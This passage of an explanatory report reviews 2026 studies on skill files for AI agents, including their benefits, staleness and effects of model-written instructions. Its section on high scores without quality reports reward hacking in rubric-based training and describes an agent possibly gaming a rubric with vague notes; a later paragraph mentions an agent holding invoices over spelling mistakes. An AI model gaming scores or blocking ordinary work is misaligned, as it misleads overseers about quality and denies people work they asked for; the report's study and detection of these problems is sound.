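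An employer should expect smaller gains from an average skill file than Li and colleagues measured. They chose files from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks where having the files made no measurable difference, and both choices favour skill files. Their tests also don't separate the effect of good advice from the effect of giving the model more text.

Focused files did better than exhaustive ones. Pass rates rose by 19.0 points on tasks with the shortest documentation and 21.5 on those with slightly more, but by only 0.7 on those with the longest. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. These comparisons are between different tasks, and only five had the longest documentation, so length may not explain the smaller gains. But it could contribute, because a long file takes up more of the limited text a model can consider at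 once.

Other tests have produced different estimates of how much the files add. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, tested about 500 public skills on 1,000 tasks. Most models completed the tasks almost as well without the files. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 93.3 out of 100 without the files and 97.5 with them for achieving the goal. Its score for following the file's prescribed method rose much more, from 59.8 to 88.0. Some rise was inevitable because an AI had written the tasks and scoring criteria from the files. The researchers also work for a company that runs a registry of skills. Even so, the result shows that a skill file can also teach an agent a firm's preferred way of doing something it could already do.

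*Signal or Noise?* (Yang, 2026) found that skill files made results slightly worse in web development. Across four models, they lowered the average success rate by 1.3% to 4.2% and increased token use by 72% to 394%. Models have seen a great deal of web development in training, so the files had less to add. Yang's results and those of Li and colleagues are compatible if a file helps only when it contains something the model lacks. *SkillLearnBench* (2026) found that some of the human-written files from SkillsBench also covered what agents could already do and missed the part of the task that was holding them back.

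It is less clear what a good file supplies. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) classified 65.7% of cases as ones in which the file kept the agent to a steady procedure, and only 4.5% as ones in which it supplied missing facts. A firm's own files may well supply missing facts more often, since public benchmarks don't depend on private details such as how many customers the gardener has.

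### When the model writes the file

Li and colleagues had agents write their own skill files in three of their configurations, and pass rates were 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than with no file. One session of the agent read the task and wrote a skill file without solving the task, and a new session then attempted the task with only that file. Files prepared by people take up experts' time, but they raised pass rates by 18 to 25 points on the same configurations.

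Bad advice explains only part of this. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the agent never opened the file. An unopened file shouldn't do harm, so something else about the procedure probably lowered the results. In some runs, writing the file used up the time for solving the task. Where agents did use their files, they could confidently repeat a mistake. One file prescribed a unit conversion that made an object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000, though Li and colleagues later changed the check to also accept that reading of the data.

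Giving the model documents to work from helps somewhat. *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared five methods of generating skill files from computer code or long documents, and tested all the files with the same model. Average success rates ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on tasks based on code, compared with 13.8% without a file, and from 21.4% to 25.0% on tasks based on documents, compared with 23.4%. Only one method did better than no file on both kinds of task, and by margins small enough to be chance. Its files scored lowest overall for structure and completeness.

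Records of earlier attempts are a better source. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had agents attempt tasks in five fields, then had a model write a skill file from the records of what worked and what failed. Across 150 combinations of field, agent and file-writing model, the files improved results on new tasks in 75% of cases and made them worse in 25%. Files based only on failed attempts did worst, which suggests that a list of mistakes is less useful than examples of the job done properly.

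This helps explain an apparent contradiction with the tutoring study by Cho and colleagues. In that study, a model's guidance worked better than the experts' own framework, but only when the model had read experts' replies. The table compares the sources.

| What the model had when it wrote the guidance | Result |
|---|---|
| The task and its files (Li and colleagues) | 8 to 12 points below no guidance |
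| Code or documents (Zhou and colleagues) | About the same as no guidance |
| Records of agents' attempts (Huang, Xu and colleagues) | Better in 75% of combinations, worse in 25% |
| Experts' replies (Cho and colleagues) | Better than the experts' own framework |

Instructions that a model writes from what it already knows give an agent little new information. Records of what experts did, or of which attempts succeeded, can add some. But the source of the instructions doesn't fully explain whether they help. In the tutoring study, even guidance written without records was better than none, perhaps because a tutor can reply well in many ways and the model that wrote the guidance also gave the scores. SkillsBench tasks, by contrast, had strict checks that an agent could fail because of a single wrong assumption.

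One benchmark is harder to reconcile with the others. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tested files on 382 workplace tasks and reports results for 13 models in the four jobs where files mattered most. Files written by a model did better than handcrafted ones in 37 of those 52 comparisons. But the handcrafted files were adapted from public ones on common subjects, such as spreadsheets and PDFs, which models already know well. The model also received the text directly, so it could not fail to open the file. The result is a good reason to let a model draft general advice, but it doesn't show that a model could have written the accountant's rule about the gardener.

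Belikova and colleagues also had an AI revise the handcrafted files once, based on agents' mistakes, which raised success rates by 3.7 to 6.7 points. A sensible approach would be for the expert to supply the facts and judgments, have a model draft the text, and use tests on real cases to decide what to keep.

Reading a skill file is not enough to judge how well it will work. Huang, Xu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skill files and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time, slightly worse than chance. When the true difference was at least five points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it usually chose the worse file. Files that worked well tended to name specific ways of failing and how to fix them, give concrete actions, and list risky things not to do. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 these three criteria, its accuracy rose to 73.8%, but they had derived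 the criteria from the same pairs. In a better test, they added the criteria to the instructions for writing new files. All nine of the resulting averages improved, though only by 1.55 points overall. People may be better judges than GPT-5.4, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Whether better models need less instruction

In SkillsBench, the strongest models did not gain the least from skill files, as they would if instructions mainly made up for a model's weakness. This matters to a manager deciding whether to spend weeks on a file that next year's model might not need. Across the 18 configurations, the correlation between the pass rate without files and the gain from having them was −0.03, effectively zero. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained only 4.1 points, while GPT-5.5, the strongest, gained 15.8 or 19.7 depending on the software around it. The largest gains went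 to models in the middle.

Results from other studies are also mixed. Shaposhnikov and colleagues found that smaller models usually gained more than larger ones from the same company, but the weakest models gained little. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), all models gained about the same when partial success counted (5.1 to 7.4 points), but stronger models were more likely to use the guidance to meet every requirement. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) reports gains of up to 31.1 points for strong and middling models and almost none for weak ones. That contrast is partly due to how the researchers chose tasks. They included only tasks where a file helped the strong models, or helped the middling ones if the strong ones were already near perfect.

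A model evidently has to be good enough to follow instructions before it can benefit from them. None of these studies included the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the gains from instructions may already have shrunk for common kinds of work. General advice will probably become unnecessary first. However good the model is, instructions will still have to include facts specific to the firm, such as that the director's limit is $5,000 or that the firm would rather pay late than lose money.

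### When the rules go out of date

Written instructions can become wrong without anyone noticing. An agent gets an error message if a skill file names a command that no longer exists. But if the director's limit rises to $10,000, the agent will keep looking for invoices just under $5,000 without any error. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls this silent staleness and points out that methods that repair a skill after an error have no error to respond to.

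One remedy is to check the assumptions behind the instructions. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) describes a program that extracts what a skill file depends on, such as a particular version of a tool, and tests whether each assumption still holds. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed. Simpler checks, which didn't identify what the skill depended on, had a false alarm rate of 40%. When the program looked for outdated skills in real use, at least 86% of its warnings were right.

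Software can check a tool's version automatically, but it can't check whether the gardener has found a second customer. The manager could end the file with a list of the facts most likely to change: the director's limit, the suppliers with few customers, and the suppliers whose regular bills come close to the limit. Each entry would have a date and the name of someone who would know if it had changed. Checking the list every three months would take a few minutes. He should also rerun the test invoices whenever the AI supplier changes the model, because the same instructions can produce different results with a new model.

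### High scores without quality

A rubric lists only some of what makes work good, so an agent can score well on it and still do poor work. The clearest evidence comes from training in which a model makes many attempts and learns to earn as many rubric points as possible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model's medical answers before and after such training. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but judges of the same kind preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they worked without it. The judges applied the rubric correctly, but it left out qualities such as precision, relevance and brevity.

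*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal. According to one AI judge, training raised the coverage of medical answers by 5.5 points but lowered their scores on criteria from physicians by 28.1. With a second judge, from the same family as the one used in training, the gain was larger (17.7 points) and the loss smaller (8.2). The measured size of the problem therefore depends heavily on the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this difference between judges to detect the problem, by tracking how far the training judge's scores rise above those of a stronger judge from another family.

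An agent that reads a rubric once is under much less pressure to exploit it than a model in training. But someone who keeps rewriting a skill file until the score goes up is also optimizing against the rubric, only more slowly. The agent could earn full marks on the rubric for notes to the accountant by naming the right warning sign in a sentence so vague that she has to open the invoice anyway. To catch this, she could occasionally compare a few notes from the old and new versions of the skill file without seeing the rubric or knowing which version produced which note. If she prefers the notes from the version with the lower score, the rubric is missing something.

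### Rules that get in the way

Detailed instructions can also keep an agent from using a better method. In SkillsBench, pass rates were lower with the files on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues examined some of these runs and found files that prescribed an unnecessarily elaborate method, replaced a simpler one that would have worked, or directed the agent to a tool it couldn't fix when something went wrong. These explanations are plausible, but the losses are small. Each task had 54 runs with files and 54 without, so the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, amounts to four fewer successes. Among 87 tasks, a few drops of that size could easily occur by chance.

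Yang's experiment is stronger evidence because it included a control, in which agents received an irrelevant skill file as long as the real one. For some models, the irrelevant file caused most of the loss seen with the real file, so most of the loss came from the extra text. For others, length made no difference, but the content of the real file lowered success by 1.1% to 1.4%. The losses were concentrated on easy tasks, where agents needed advice least.

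A file that suits one job can also make an agent worse at another. Belikova and colleagues had an AI improve a skill file for handling PDFs, using records of either project managers' or data scientists' tasks. Each version improved results in its own job, by 11.7 and 6.2 points, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points in the other. Project managers mostly wanted summaries from PDFs, while data scientists wanted the data.

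These results favour instructions that state where they apply and leave the agent free to choose a method unless the method matters. Prohibitions may be especially useful. In Yang's experiment, rules about what to avoid worked better than material full of examples. In the study by Huang, Xu and colleagues, a list of risky actions was one of the features that distinguished good files. A prohibition such as "never take the phone number from the invoice" rules out one serious mistake and leaves every other choice open.

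The accountant's exceptions cover some of the cases where a rule gives the wrong answer, but she can't foresee all of them. She could add a line to the file telling the agent to hold the invoice and explain why whenever a rule seems wrong. The agent would then neither follow a bad rule nor quietly ignore a good one, and each explanation would give her a case to consider for the next version. She would have to test whether agents use the line sparingly, since "If in doubt, hold" also looked sensible until it led the agent to hold invoices over spelling mistakes.
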